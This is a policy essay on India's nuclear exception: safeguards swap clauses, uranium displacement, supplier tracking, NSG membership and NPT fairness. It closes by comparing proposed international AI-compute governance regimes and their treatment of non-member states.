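India could gain more from a special rule for uranium. The IAEA may accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less. A tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent contains 40 kilograms of uranium-235, so India could release it from safeguards by substituting about 54 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium (40 ÷ 0.74). India's enrichment plant could then turn the tonne into about 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 30 per cent, roughly the level India is thought to use in submarines. This would save about nine tonnes of natural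 uranium and much of the enrichment work.

India imports the low-enriched fuel for its power stations on condition that it uses the fuel only for peaceful purposes. Ending IAEA safeguards would not release India from this promise to the supplier, and the IAEA would have good reason to refuse a request to end them. But a supplier that did not know where its uranium was could not easily tell whether India had kept the promise.

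Paragraph 27 allows temporary swaps while India reprocesses used fuel. India can follow the rules of paragraph 30(d), or for up to six months it can put highly enriched uranium under safeguards in place of the plutonium. That uranium must be at least 90 per cent uranium-235, with enough uranium-235 to match the weight of the plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials assumes that India enriches uranium to between 30 and 45 per cent, so India probably has no suitable uranium.

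### Plants that handle both kinds of material

Paragraph 84 covers reprocessing plants that India has not listed. India and the IAEA may agthat inspectors will watch only the storage area until the inspected fuel moves into the rest of the plant. If the operators can keep inspected and uninspected material apart, inspectors measure the inspected part separately. If they cannot, safeguards cover everything in that campaign, the run between two wash-outs of the equipment. At the end, India and the IAEA choose which part of the output will stay under safeguards.

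That choice matters if the used fuel varies in quality. India would prefer to keep the plutonium from fuel that spent little time in a reactor and leave the rest under inspection. Paragraph 84 has no quality test like the one in paragraph 30(d), so the IAEA would have to insist on a fair division during negotiations.

The rules for fuel factories are stricter. When India blends plutonium there and the inspected plutonium contributes less than 30 per cent of the fissionable isotopes, paragraph 96 sets how much of the blend must stay under safeguards. The weight of that portion, multiplied by the square of its fissionable share, must be at least as large as the same product for the inspected plutonium that went in.

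For example, a factory blends 20 kilograms of inspected weapon-grade plutonium, which is 94 per cent fissionable, with 80 kilograms of uninspected reactor-grade plutonium, which is 74 per cent fissionable. The blend is 78 per cent fissionable, and at least 29 kilograms of it must stay under safeguards (20 × 0.94² ÷ 0.78² ≈ 29). That leaves India with 71 uninspected kilograms. Blending has slightly improved the quality of its uninspected plutonium but reduced the amount by 9 kilograms, so it is a poor way to collect material for bombs.

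Under paragraph 25, India may also load inspected fuel into an unlisted reactor alongside its own fuel. If the inspected fuel supplies a quarter of the fissionable isotopes, only a quarter of the plutonium produced comes under safeguards, so a reactor that made 100 kilograms would leave India 75 kilograms free of inspection. If the inspected share reached 30 per cent, all 100 kilograms would come under safeguards. Carlson is right that safeguarded material can help make unsafeguarded plutonium, though in this case India could have made the 75 kilograms with its own fuel alone.

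Paragraph 32 lets India free heavy water from safeguards by substituting the same amount at an equal or better concentration. Heavy water in a working reactor slowly builds up tritium, a form of hydrogen that weapon designers use to increase the force of an explosion. Fresh heavy water contains very little tritium, so India could obtain some by swapping fresh for used while still meeting the terms. India would have little need to do this, however, because its eight uninspected power reactors also produce tritium.

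### How much the clauses matter

India has little reason at present to use most of these options. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that India holds 0.4 tonnes of plutonium separated from inspected reactors and 9.9 tonnes from uninspected ones. If India wanted reactor-grade plutonium for its breeders or for weapons, it would draw on the larger stock, which it can use without anyone's consent.

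The clauses do more to limit what other governments can learn. After a lawful swap, the agreement no longer covers the plutonium that was removed, so the IAEA could still truthfully report that all safeguarded items remained in peaceful use. The agency may not publish details of its work in India, and other governments may never hear of the swap. Carlson (2018), in *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, describes an unverified "grey zone" between civilian and military material and concludes that the arrangements are insufficient to show that India gets no military benefit from safeguarded material.

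Robertson and Carlson propose that India give up the options that let it use safeguarded items to produce unsafeguarded material, and that it put the sensitive parts of its power industry under continuous safeguards. India would lose very little by giving up the options if it isn't using them, so it is sensible for suppliers to ask for this. The second change would mean admitting inspectors to plants that India fought to keep closed to them. In 2018 Carlson thought that the NSG was unlikely to admit India unless India amended the Separation Plan and the agreement, but India had already obtained the trade without membership.

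India can point out that most of the rules come from INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's item-specific safeguards model from the 1960s, and that the important swaps need the agency's consent. That is a fair defence of the agreement's text but a weaker defence of its result, because the IAEA wrote the model before any state had a programme divided like India's.

### The displacement calculation

Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana, physicists from Pakistan and India, were more concerned about uranium that never comes under safeguards. In their 2006 study, also a chapter in the collection edited by Sokolski, they examined displacement, or what India could do with its own uranium once other countries fuelled its inspected reactors.

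In December 2005 K. Subrahmanyam, India's most prominent strategic thinker, wrote in The Times of India that the country should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for making weapon-grade plutonium.

The size of the effect depends on how much uranium each group of reactors needs. The table is based on the assumption that all the reactors in the 2006 plan are finished, run at 80 per cent of full output, turn 30 per cent of their heat into electricity and produce the usual 6,700 megawatt-days from each tonne of uranium. It leaves out reactors from foreign suppliers.

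| User | Natural uranium a year | Possible source after 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Indian-built reactors opened to inspection (1,760 MW) | About 255 tonnes | Imports |
| Eight reactors kept closed (2,350 MW) | About 340 tonnes | India only |
| CIRUS and Dhruva | About 35 tonnes | India only |
| Enrichment for submarine fuel | About 10 tonnes | India only |

India's mines produced about 300 tonnes of uranium a year. India would have been short by some 340 tonnes a year without imports, and by about 85 with imports for the inspected reactors. In 2008, displacement therefore eased a shortage, and India would have a surplus for other uses only when its mines produced more than about 385 tonnes a year.

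A uranium surplus could be used to make weapon-grade plutonium in a 220-megawatt power reactor. Operators would take the fuel out after about 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, so the reactor would need about 214 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32. Reactors of this type make a little under a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so this one would produce about 190 kilograms a year. The imports would save more than the extra 180 tonnes of uranium needed.

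Mian and his colleagues reached a similar figure, up to 200 kilograms a year, compared with about 30 from CIRUS and Dhruva. At five kilograms a warhead, a common assumption, those two reactors could supply six new warheads a year, and adding the 200 kilograms would raise the total to about 46. They acknowledged that this would be difficult in practice, because the refuelling machines would have to work nearly seven times as fast as designed. India would also have to reprocess far more fuel. The 200 kilograms is therefore the most the uranium would allow, and India would probably produce less.

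The prototype breeder needs no such change in operation. Its core burns reactor-grade plutonium, while its uranium blanket produces nearly pure plutonium-239, which weapon designers prefer. Mian and his colleagues estimated that the reactor could make about 130 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, four times the combined output of CIRUS and Dhruva.

The breeder can stay uninspected only if its plutonium comes from uninspected reactors. Imported uranium helps supply that plutonium indirectly, without ever entering a bomb itself. It fuels an inspected reactor, which frees Indian uranium for an uninspected one, and the used fuel from the uninspected reactor supplies the breeder.

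### Tellis's reply

Ashley Tellis of the Carnegie Endowment, who had advised the Bush administration on the deal, answered the critics in *Atoms for War?* (2006). He argued that India's uranium reserves, about 78,000 tonnes, were already enough for any arsenal it might want. He calculated the effect of using a quarter of the cores of the eight reactors closed to inspection to make weapon-grade plutonium for the rest of the reactors' lives. Together with CIRUS and Dhruva, they would need at most about 30,000 tonnes of uranium, and India could build more than 2,000 extra weapons. It had shown no sign of wanting nearly that many. Tellis treated the fuel shortage as a temporary failure of mining and milling.

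Tellis considered how much uranium India had in the ground, while Mian and his colleagues considered how much it could mine and process each year. Both can be right. A country with plentiful ore and poor mines has no permanent limit on its arsenal, but for some years it must choose between using its uranium for electricity and using it for plutonium.

India's behaviour during the shortage supports Tellis's argument. The government kept CIRUS and Dhruva fully fuelled throughout, so uranium imports could not have raised their output. To make much more plutonium, India would have had to build another production reactor, finish the breeder or change how it ran its power stations.

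But Tellis's reply does not rule out that imports made a difference. Before the deal, a prime minister who wanted to switch a power reactor to weapons production would have had to explain even longer power cuts. Imported fuel removed much of that deterrent. Sokolski also saw a legal problem for the suppliers, because Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping a country like India make weapons. On his reading, the United States could not supply reactor fuel unless it was sure the fuel would not indirectly increase Indian weapons production. Tellis's argument about what India wanted partly eases that concern, but intentions can change during the life of a reactor.

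### What India has built since

The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives these estimates of India's stocks, with its enriched uranium dated to the beginning of 2024:

| Material | Estimate | Under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 0.7 tonnes, give or take 0.16 | No |
| Plutonium separated from uninspected power reactors | 9.9 tonnes, give or take 5.3 | No |
| Plutonium separated from inspected power reactors | 0.4 tonnes | Yes |
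| Uranium enriched to about 30 per cent | 5.7 tonnes, give or take 2 | No |

In 2006 Mian and his colleagues estimated the weapon-grade stock at about half a tonne. If both estimates are roughly right, the stock has grown by little more than 10 kilograms a year. Even at the top of the panel's range, the growth would be about 20 kilograms a year, far below the 200 that displaced uranium might have allowed. India closed CIRUS in 2010 and has had only Dhruva as a dedicated production reactor since then.

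India's warhead count also grew, from 180 to about 190 in the year to January 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. Pakistan's total stayed at about 170. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that military stockpiles worldwide grew by about 130 warheads over the same year, so India's share of the increase was small. The panel on fissile materials gives a lower figure for India, about 170.

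The estimated plutonium stock is barely large enough for the estimated number of warheads. Divided among 190 warheads, 0.7 tonnes comes to 3.7 kilograms each, while Rajaraman estimates that India's 1974 device used 5 to 7 kilograms. Newer designs may well need less, the true stock may lie near the top of the range, or India may have fewer warheads than SIPRI estimates. If the arsenal is growing by ten warheads a year, Dhruva alone would be unlikely to supply enough plutonium, because a 100-megawatt reactor can hardly make more than about 30 kilograms a year. The panel mentions reported plans for another reactor of that size on the east coast.

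So far, the arsenal has grown more as Tellis expected than as his opponents feared. But the slow build-up does not prove that imports had no effect, because nobody knows how fast India would have armed without them. It might have built just as many warheads and had more power cuts, or used more of its own uranium for electricity and built fewer warheads.

The effect of displacement is easier to see in the uninspected power reactors. By 2017 all eight were running close to full capacity on Indian uranium. They could hardly have done so if the eight Indian-built reactors under inspection had still been drawing on the same supply. If a continuing shortage had held the uninspected reactors to half power, they would have made only half of the 1,250 kilograms or so of plutonium that they can make in a year.

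That plutonium is not weapon-grade, and most of it probably remains in used fuel. Ahmed cites the same panel's 2016 estimate that 5.1 tonnes, give or take 0.4, had been separated from uninspected power reactors. The newer estimate is nearly double that, at 9.9 tonnes, but its margin of error is so wide that the stock might not have grown at all.

Analysts disagree about whether to count this stock as military. Ramachandran wrote in 2005 that it made no sense to use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons when India had reactors that made a better kind. Ahmed replies that reactor-grade plutonium would still work in a bomb and that Pakistan's planners have to consider everything India could use. He is right about how cautious planners behave, but at eight kilograms a weapon, his method counts the 9.9 tonnes as enough for more than 1,200 weapons. India has had such material for decades, and there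 is no good public evidence that it has built an arsenal from this plutonium.

The breeder could make this argument much less important by turning part of the stock into weapon-grade plutonium. Robertson and Carlson expected it to start in April 2016, but it started ten years later. None of the stockpile figures includes plutonium from its blanket. If India reprocesses the blanket separately and keeps the product for weapons, its production of plutonium for weapons could rise severalfold within a few years. If it mixes the blanket plutonium back into breeder fuel, as its civilian plan would suggest, the weapons stock may hardly change. Inspectors could tell which of these India was doing, but they have no access.

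### Suppliers who want to follow their uranium

Several exporters want to track their own uranium, in addition to the IAEA's checks. Carlson explains that Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union normally require a buyer to account for their material separately. They also ask for a say before the buyer reprocesses it, enriches it above 20 per cent or passes it to another country.

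India refused to let suppliers track their material and said that IAEA safeguards were enough. But the IAEA does not distinguish uranium by origin. If an Indian reactor burns Canadian and Kazakh uranium together, the agency can confirm that all of it is under safeguards, but its accounts do not show which plutonium came from Canadian fuel, so Canada cannot check whether India has kept the conditions of sale. Carlson found India's refusal hard to understand, since modern accounting could easily produce the figures. India may have objected to the principle of supplier tracking more than to the paperwork, as it had argued since the 1960s against special supervision by a few powerful states.

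The suppliers have settled the matter in different ways.

Canada had more reason than most to insist on tracking, because India had used a Canadian reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 explosion. Yet Canada's agreement with India was in force by 2015, while India was still refusing tracking. In April of that year, the Canadian company Cameco agreed to sell India about 3,000 tonnes of uranium over five years, as much as India's mines had produced in a decade before the deal. Canada evidently accepted weaker terms than usual, unless India privately made an exception.

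The United States could not put its 2007 agreement fully into operation for years, partly because of tracking. After President Obama's visit in January 2015, officials seemed to have found a solution that Carlson calls a "bubble". America would supply uranium only as finished fuel for American-built reactors, and the fuel would remain in a closed circuit within India's industry. India would report how it ran the reactors so that American officials could calculate the plutonium produced. This would be a workable form of tracking, but India has no new American reactors to apply it to. The reprocessing arrangement, which uses dedicated plants, follows the same idea. Harvey notes in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* that only Japan and the European atomic energy community had previously received such advance consent.

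**Australia** has more than a third of the world's uranium. Its 2014 agreement with India entered into force in November 2015, but the two governments finalised the administrative arrangement for long-term exports only on 9 July 2026. In the Press Information Bureau's *India-Australia Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the Indian government promises that all Australian uranium will remain under IAEA safeguards. The document mentions procedures for carrying out the agreement, but not separate tracking. Australia may have obtained some form of separate tracking during the delay, or may have decided, like Canada, to sell without it.

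Carlson also describes a gap that could do more harm than a lack of tracking. India must place imported uranium under safeguards only if its arrangement with the supplier requires it. The NPT obliges every established exporter to set this requirement, but in 2015 Carlson did not know whether all of India's suppliers were doing so. If one was not, India could load that supplier's uranium directly into its uninspected reactors.

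Tracking would make it harder for India to misuse a swap, since a supplier could ask where its own material had gone, but it would do nothing about displacement. Even if Australia followed every kilogram it sold from the port to the storage pool, India would still have the same amount of its own uranium left over. Only a limit on India's production of weapon material would address that. Sokolski suggested in 2007 that the United States seek a pledge from India not to raise its weapons production above its level at the time, and Carlson later urged India to stop making weapon material. No supplier has made either a condition of sale.

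## Whether the exception made the rules fairer

India had complained since the 1960s that the NPT divided states into two classes with unequal duties. Since 2008, India's own position has matched neither class.

| | Nuclear weapons | NPT duty to negotiate disarmament | IAEA inspection | Nuclear trade with NSG members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Allowed | Yes, with no deadline | Some civilian facilities | Yes |
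| Other NPT members | Forbidden | Yes, with no deadline | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Yes |
| India | Outside the treaty | None | Facilities on the Annex, and material that leaves them | Yes, for inspected facilities |
| Pakistan and Israel | Outside the treaty | None | Named items | No, apart from disputed exceptions |

The deal left the inequalities that India had described largely unchanged. It relieved India of one consequence of its position, the loss of trade. Carlson points out that India made no promise comparable to Article VI, the disarmament clause it had called too weak in 1968.

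The exception added a third class of state, which includes only India. That could still be an improvement if the inspections were worth having, or if other states could earn the same terms.

### The case for bringing India in

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, whose inspectors would have to carry out the inspections, supported the deal from the start. When Bush and Singh announced the Separation Plan in March 2006, he called it a step towards "universalisation" of safeguards (IAEA 2006). Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, publicly cited his support that May, while Congress was considering the exemption.

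He gave fuller reasons on 1 August 2008, after the Board approved the safeguards agreement. In remarks published by the IAEA, he told reporters that India, Pakistan and Israel had a fifth of the world's population and that a debate about eliminating nuclear weapons had to include them. He hoped every nuclear-armed state would now stop testing until the CTBT took effect, and stop making material for nuclear weapons until a treaty banned it.

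His argument about inspections has held up fairly well. Inspectors gained permanent access to eight Indian-built reactors that no supplier had a claim on, and India has since listed others. India also agreed to follow the suppliers' export rules, which matters because a country with its own reactor industry could one day undercut them.

The hopes for disarmament have not come true. Neither treaty is in force, and in 2015 Carlson still listed India, Pakistan and North Korea as the three countries producing material for weapons. ElBaradei expected India to move closer to the disarmament debate once other states stopped isolating it. Perhaps it did, but the suppliers had not asked India to limit its weapons, so they could not hold it to any limit.

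### The case that staying outside paid

Most NPT members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted full-scope safeguards, and access to nuclear trade was part of what they got in return. The NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992, after a committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference recommended it.

The 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent also endorsed two conditions for nuclear supply. According to the NSG's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the parties agreed that new buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status should accept full-scope safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. India met neither condition in 2008. The 1995 decision did not legally bind suppliers, but it was one of the assurances that non-nuclear members received at the conference where they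 gave up their power to refuse an extension.

South Africa shows why members could feel cheated. It built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then dismantled them and opened all its nuclear material to inspectors. India kept its weapons and kept making material for more, yet it can now buy a reactor from the same companies as South Africa. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-India Nuclear Deal Fails Nonproliferation Test* (2006) accused the White House of having "sold out core American nonproliferation values". Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland, all of which have full-scope safeguards, were among the governments that resisted the exception in 2008.

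Critics' fear that other states would copy India is less convincing. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear explosion for its exemption, ran short of uranium, and succeeded when an American president wanted a strong partner in Asia. A government thinking of leaving the NPT could hardly count on the same luck. It would also be abandoning a treaty it had joined, whereas India never joined. But the members who kept their side of the bargain have a grievance even if no other state copies India.

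### An exception or a set of criteria

An exception names a country. Criteria name conditions, and any country that meets them can claim the benefit.

The NSG waiver is an exception for India alone. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) permits transfers "to India", so it would not help another state that made the same promises and opened the same share of its reactors to inspection. Under general criteria, an outsider would know in advance what it had to do, and a supplier that refused a qualified applicant would have to explain why. The suppliers, however, would lose control over who qualifies. The United States wanted nuclear trade with India but not with Pakistan, so a named exception suited it.

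Criteria can be unfair too. The NPT's 1967 cut-off names no country, but only five could ever meet it. A fair criterion has to depend on something a state can still do. That action should also be one that other states want, or the criterion will encourage the wrong behaviour, as a rule that rewarded nuclear tests would.

The NSG already had something like criteria for membership, as distinct from trade with the group. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, explains that in 2001 the members agreed on five factors to consider when a state applied. One was full compliance with the NPT, but the guidance did not strictly require it. France was itself outside the treaty when it helped to found the group. Because the guidance was ambiguous, members could admit India for political reasons, but opponents could also cite it to refuse.

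After the 2016 applications, Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the NSG and now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials to draft criteria that would let India in and could also apply to later candidates, including Pakistan. One government objected to the procedure, and others suspected that the draft favoured India over Pakistan.

India and its opponents have switched sides in the argument over equal rules since the 1960s. India once demanded equal rules for everyone but now wants the NSG to judge it on its own record alone. Pakistan and China want non-discriminatory criteria for all states outside the NPT. Each government's position matches its interests, as India's did in 1968, but that doesn't make the argument for common criteria wrong.

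### Pakistan's claim to the same terms

If the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) turned India's 2008 promises into criteria and applied them to Pakistan, Pakistan could promise to keep refraining from nuclear tests, as it has since May 1998. It could also sign an additional protocol as limited as India's and follow the NSG's export guidelines. It would do better than India on power reactors, because all of Pakistan's were imported under safeguards, while India keeps eight outside safeguards.

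Pakistan's export record is the main difficulty. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its work on enrichment, had shared the technology with secret programmes in Iran, Libya and North Korea. Suppliers have good reason to treat this as relevant, and a criterion about past transfers would distinguish India from Pakistan on grounds other than friendship. But if one such breach disqualified a state permanently, Pakistan would face another rule it could never satisfy, like the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states. A requirement of, for example, twenty years of clean exports under an effective law would give it something to work towards. Pakistan has tightened its controls since 2004, though Hibbs reports that some suppliers think it lacks a track record and is not ready.

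Pakistan has meanwhile bought reactors without meeting the full-scope condition. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, recounts that in 2004 China justified selling reactors to Pakistan under the NSG's exemption for agreements made before 1992. Other members replied that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. Russia had made similar claims for its sales to India from the late 1990s. China continues to export reactors to Pakistan despite these objections. Pakistan can therefore buy reactors only from a seller willing to interpret the rules loosely, while the whole group has formally agreed to allow sales to India.

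The proposed treaty to end the production of weapon material raises a harder problem. In 2009 Pakistan began blocking negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament. It argues that a treaty covering only future production would freeze India's advantage in existing stocks, and its diplomats have said the NSG waiver widens that advantage. India had made much the same argument about the CTBT. Pakistan has reason to worry whatever India intends to do with its uninspected reactor-grade plutonium, because Pakistan has no comparable reserve.

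How much of this did the deal cause? The dates help to sort it out.

| Pakistan's conduct | Before the Joint Statement of July 2005 | After the waiver of September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Programme under way from the 1970s; tests in 1998 | Further production of weapon material |
| Reactors from China | China already using the pre-1992 exception | More sales on the same argument |
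| Treaty on weapon material | Demands that it deal with existing stocks | Block on negotiations from 2009 |
| NSG | A target of its export controls | Application to join in 2016 |

Pakistan was building weapons to match India's long before Bush met Singh, and China had found its legal argument for reactor sales to Pakistan a year before that meeting. The waiver probably made it harder for other suppliers to shame China, but it did not create the trade. The deal is more likely to have contributed to Pakistan's block on the production treaty. Pakistan was already concerned about existing stocks in the 1990s and might have blocked the talks anyway, but imported uranium did free some of India's own for other uses. Carlson has suggested that India offer Pakistan a bilateral halt in production. Such an offer would show how much of Pakistan's objection depends on India's programme, but India has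 not made one.

### India's bid to join the suppliers

India can already buy what it needs under the waiver, which the NSG could withdraw only by consensus, so membership would add little to its trade. But India has no vote on the rules. In the waiver, the NSG only asked its chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which India promised in 2008 to follow.

In 2010 the Obama administration announced its support for India joining the NSG, and India formally applied in 2016. China encouraged Pakistan to apply at about the same time. World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* reports that the members discussed the question in Seoul on 23 and 24 June and put off a decision, agreeing only to continue talks on the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT.

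NSG meetings are confidential, so what is known about who objected comes mainly from the press and from diplomats speaking privately. Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India* reports that China's negotiator, Wang Qun, who was unusually open, called NPT membership one of five criteria the whole group had set. This overstated the 2001 guidance, which treated membership only as a factor to consider. China's alliance with Pakistan and its rivalry with India give it other reasons to resist India's entry.

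The smaller objectors are harder to dismiss. Shortly before the Seoul meeting, Williams (2016) wrote in *A Path Forward on Indian NSG Membership* that India might win over some governments, such as Switzerland, by doing more for nonproliferation, while others, such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, might refuse on principle as long as India stayed outside the NPT. Switzerland had assured Prime Minister Narendra Modi of its support weeks before the meeting, but Scroll.in reported that it joined the opponents in Seoul.

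Some members also had practical doubts. India already follows the guidelines, so the group would gain little from admitting it, and a forty-ninth government would make consensus harder to reach. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's membership indefinitely. The members could require each newcomer to promise not to block the other, but that would weaken the consensus rule that protects them all.

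A year later, The Hans India (2017) reported another meeting without a decision, in Bern. According to Carlson, by January 2018 NSG members were reportedly considering a criterion requiring clear and strict separation of civilian from other facilities, present and future. India would struggle to meet it without changing its Separation Plan, because it has reserved the right to classify each new reactor as it likes. The NSG has made no membership decision since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia are now also waiting to join.

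Between 2016 and 2018, India did join the other three export-control groups, which cover missile technology, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. None of them requires members to comply with the NPT. China belongs to none of them, so it had no vote on India's entry. Either fact might explain the difference, but the admissions alone cannot show which mattered more.

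India hoped that its record in these groups would help its nuclear application. Hibbs found that the record had instead hurt the application with some officials. One told him that "India has been difficult" in the groups, but confidentiality rules prevented the official from giving details. Western members also criticised India for working with Russia on a long-range cruise missile soon after it joined the missile group.

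In July 2025 the Indian government told parliament that its application to join the NSG was still under consideration. It understood that no member explicitly opposed India and that the objections were procedural, "ostensibly on grounds of India's non-NPT status" (Department of Atomic Energy, *India's Application for Membership to the NSG*, 2025). It had no plan to sign the NPT to gain membership. The year before, however, Hibbs had heard that several important suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not want India admitted at that time, although some officially supported its admission. Both accounts could be true, since a government can promise support in public and let China take the blame for keeping India out.

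The chair's statement from the NSG's meeting in Cape Town, which ended on 25 July 2025, did not mention India or any application. India has continued to collect endorsements. On 15 June 2026, during a visit by Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, a phrase that commits it to very little. The EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* doubts that India's new nuclear law will change the outcome. The law probably won't, because it deals with private investment and liability, while the objections concern the NPT and Pakistan.

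### How NPT members responded

No member left the NPT in the ten years after the NSG exempted India in 2008. In 2010, the treaty's review conference agreed on an action plan that encouraged all states to use multilaterally agreed guidelines in their own export controls. This suggests that the exception did not badly damage the treaty, since one might expect members of a badly damaged treaty to leave it or to stop supporting its export controls.

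The later review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) reports that the conference held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 did too. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia rejected language about a Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. These failures should not be counted as a delayed effect of the Indian deal.

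*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered at the 2026 conference on behalf of the NSG's chair, reviewed four years of the group's work without mentioning India or the waiting applicants. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at a side event listed a "common, non-discriminatory standard for transfers" among its goals. They also listed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, from which the group has exempted one country, India, by name. The chair speaks for 48 governments, including China and the United States, and so has good reason to avoid the subject. This silence is therefore poor evidence that the members consider it settled.

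The exception may also have affected bargaining over nuclear trade. World Politics Review's *India's Latest IAEA Deal Too Little, Too Late to Undo NPT Damage* said in 2014 that the deal had arguably made it harder for the United States to insist on strict terms with South Korea, Vietnam and Iran. A South Korean negotiator could ask why an ally inside the treaty should accept tighter limits on reprocessing than a nuclear-armed state outside it. But South Korea could already point to Japan, an NPT member with American consent to reprocess. And in 2009, within months of the waiver, the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with Washington. American terms have varied considerably between partners, and it is hard to tell how much the Indian exception contributed to that.

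The best-documented change is inside the NSG. Williams thought consensus would be harder to reach in 2016 than in 2008 because some members still resented the American pressure and disliked how India had carried out its promises. After making one exception, members were reluctant to make another and began to discuss general criteria instead. The Carnegie Endowment urged them in 2016 to adopt a policy for all states outside the NPT, arguing in part that the group's purpose had been unclear since the waiver.

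The resistance of Austria, Ireland and New Zealand is some evidence about legitimacy, meaning whether states accept a rule because they think it right. These countries have no nuclear power industry to protect and no quarrel with India, and they risked annoying both India and the United States, so they probably resisted on principle. Members' decisions to stay in the NPT are much weaker evidence of whether they thought the exception fair, because most had joined to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb, and India's exemption did not change what their neighbours had promised.

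## Self-selected inspection for AI powers outside a leading group

India won its exception to rules that had governed nuclear trade for decades. Comparable rules for AI are mostly proposals, so governments could still decide in advance how to treat a country that refuses to join. Two published proposals discuss such countries at some length, but neither would let a state choose which of its sites inspectors may enter. Anyone who wants an Indian-style arrangement for AI therefore has to adapt it from India's nuclear agreement.

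### How two proposals treat outsiders

Both proposals rely on controlling specialised chips. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust step by step during training. Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the largest runs use thousands of chips for months. Governments can count chips and restrict their sale, which is very hard to do with ideas.

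*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than some leading open models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

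A country that stayed out of the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could also respond to signs of a superintelligence project in any country, whether or not it had signed, with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues mention India, Pakistan and Israel as states that acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT. They add that a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a leading group could not let even one country build superintelligence outside the agreement, as India built nuclear weapons outside the NPT.

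Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a less severe proposal and does not want to halt development. An international agency would write safety standards, check that states and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. A second agreement would allow large sales of advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. Belfield thinks the members would probably be the United States and its allies, without China.

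| | Draft treaty | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Required of an outsider | Limits on training; all but the smallest groups of chips in declared sites | Regulation of advanced AI at home; monitoring by the agency |
| Offered in return | Chips and chip-making under supervision | Advanced chips; help with skills and computing infrastructure |
| Penalty for refusal | No chips; possible sanctions, sabotage or force | No large purchases of advanced chips |
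| Inspection of the leaders | Mainly by each other | By the agency |
| Control of the rules | The United States and China, by consensus | Shared standards agreed by members |

The draft treaty meets some of India's old objections to the NPT, because the United States and China would accept inspectors and the same limits on training as everyone else. But those two countries would have more power over how the treaty is run. They would start as the only members of its Executive Council and could amend the text by themselves, while other parties could only make recommendations. The Council would have to approve any inspection of a suspected secret site unanimously, so either country could block one, apparently even on its own territory.

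The leaders would also keep the models they had built before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025. The draft restricts further training of these models but lets people keep using them. India made almost the same complaint about the CTBT, under which the nuclear powers would keep their test data. The complaint has less force here because the weights of many such models are public, but the most capable ones generally belong to a few American companies.

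Belfield's version has a different imbalance. All members would follow the same standards, but the penalty for breaking them would be the loss of imported chips. That threatens Saudi Arabia much more than the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield concedes that critics could accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of drawing an unfair line between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He replies that American export controls already deny some countries chips, and that his agreement would at least give them a way to regain access.

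### What exists in late 2026

No binding international regime for inspecting AI development appears to exist as of early October 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. These measures fall far short of allowing each country to inspect the other's data centres. The next exchange is due by November.

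National rules are not much help to an inspector either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the main American, European and British measures and found that they relied on companies to report their own computing and included no independent technical means of checking the figures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American order also required reports above a threshold, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

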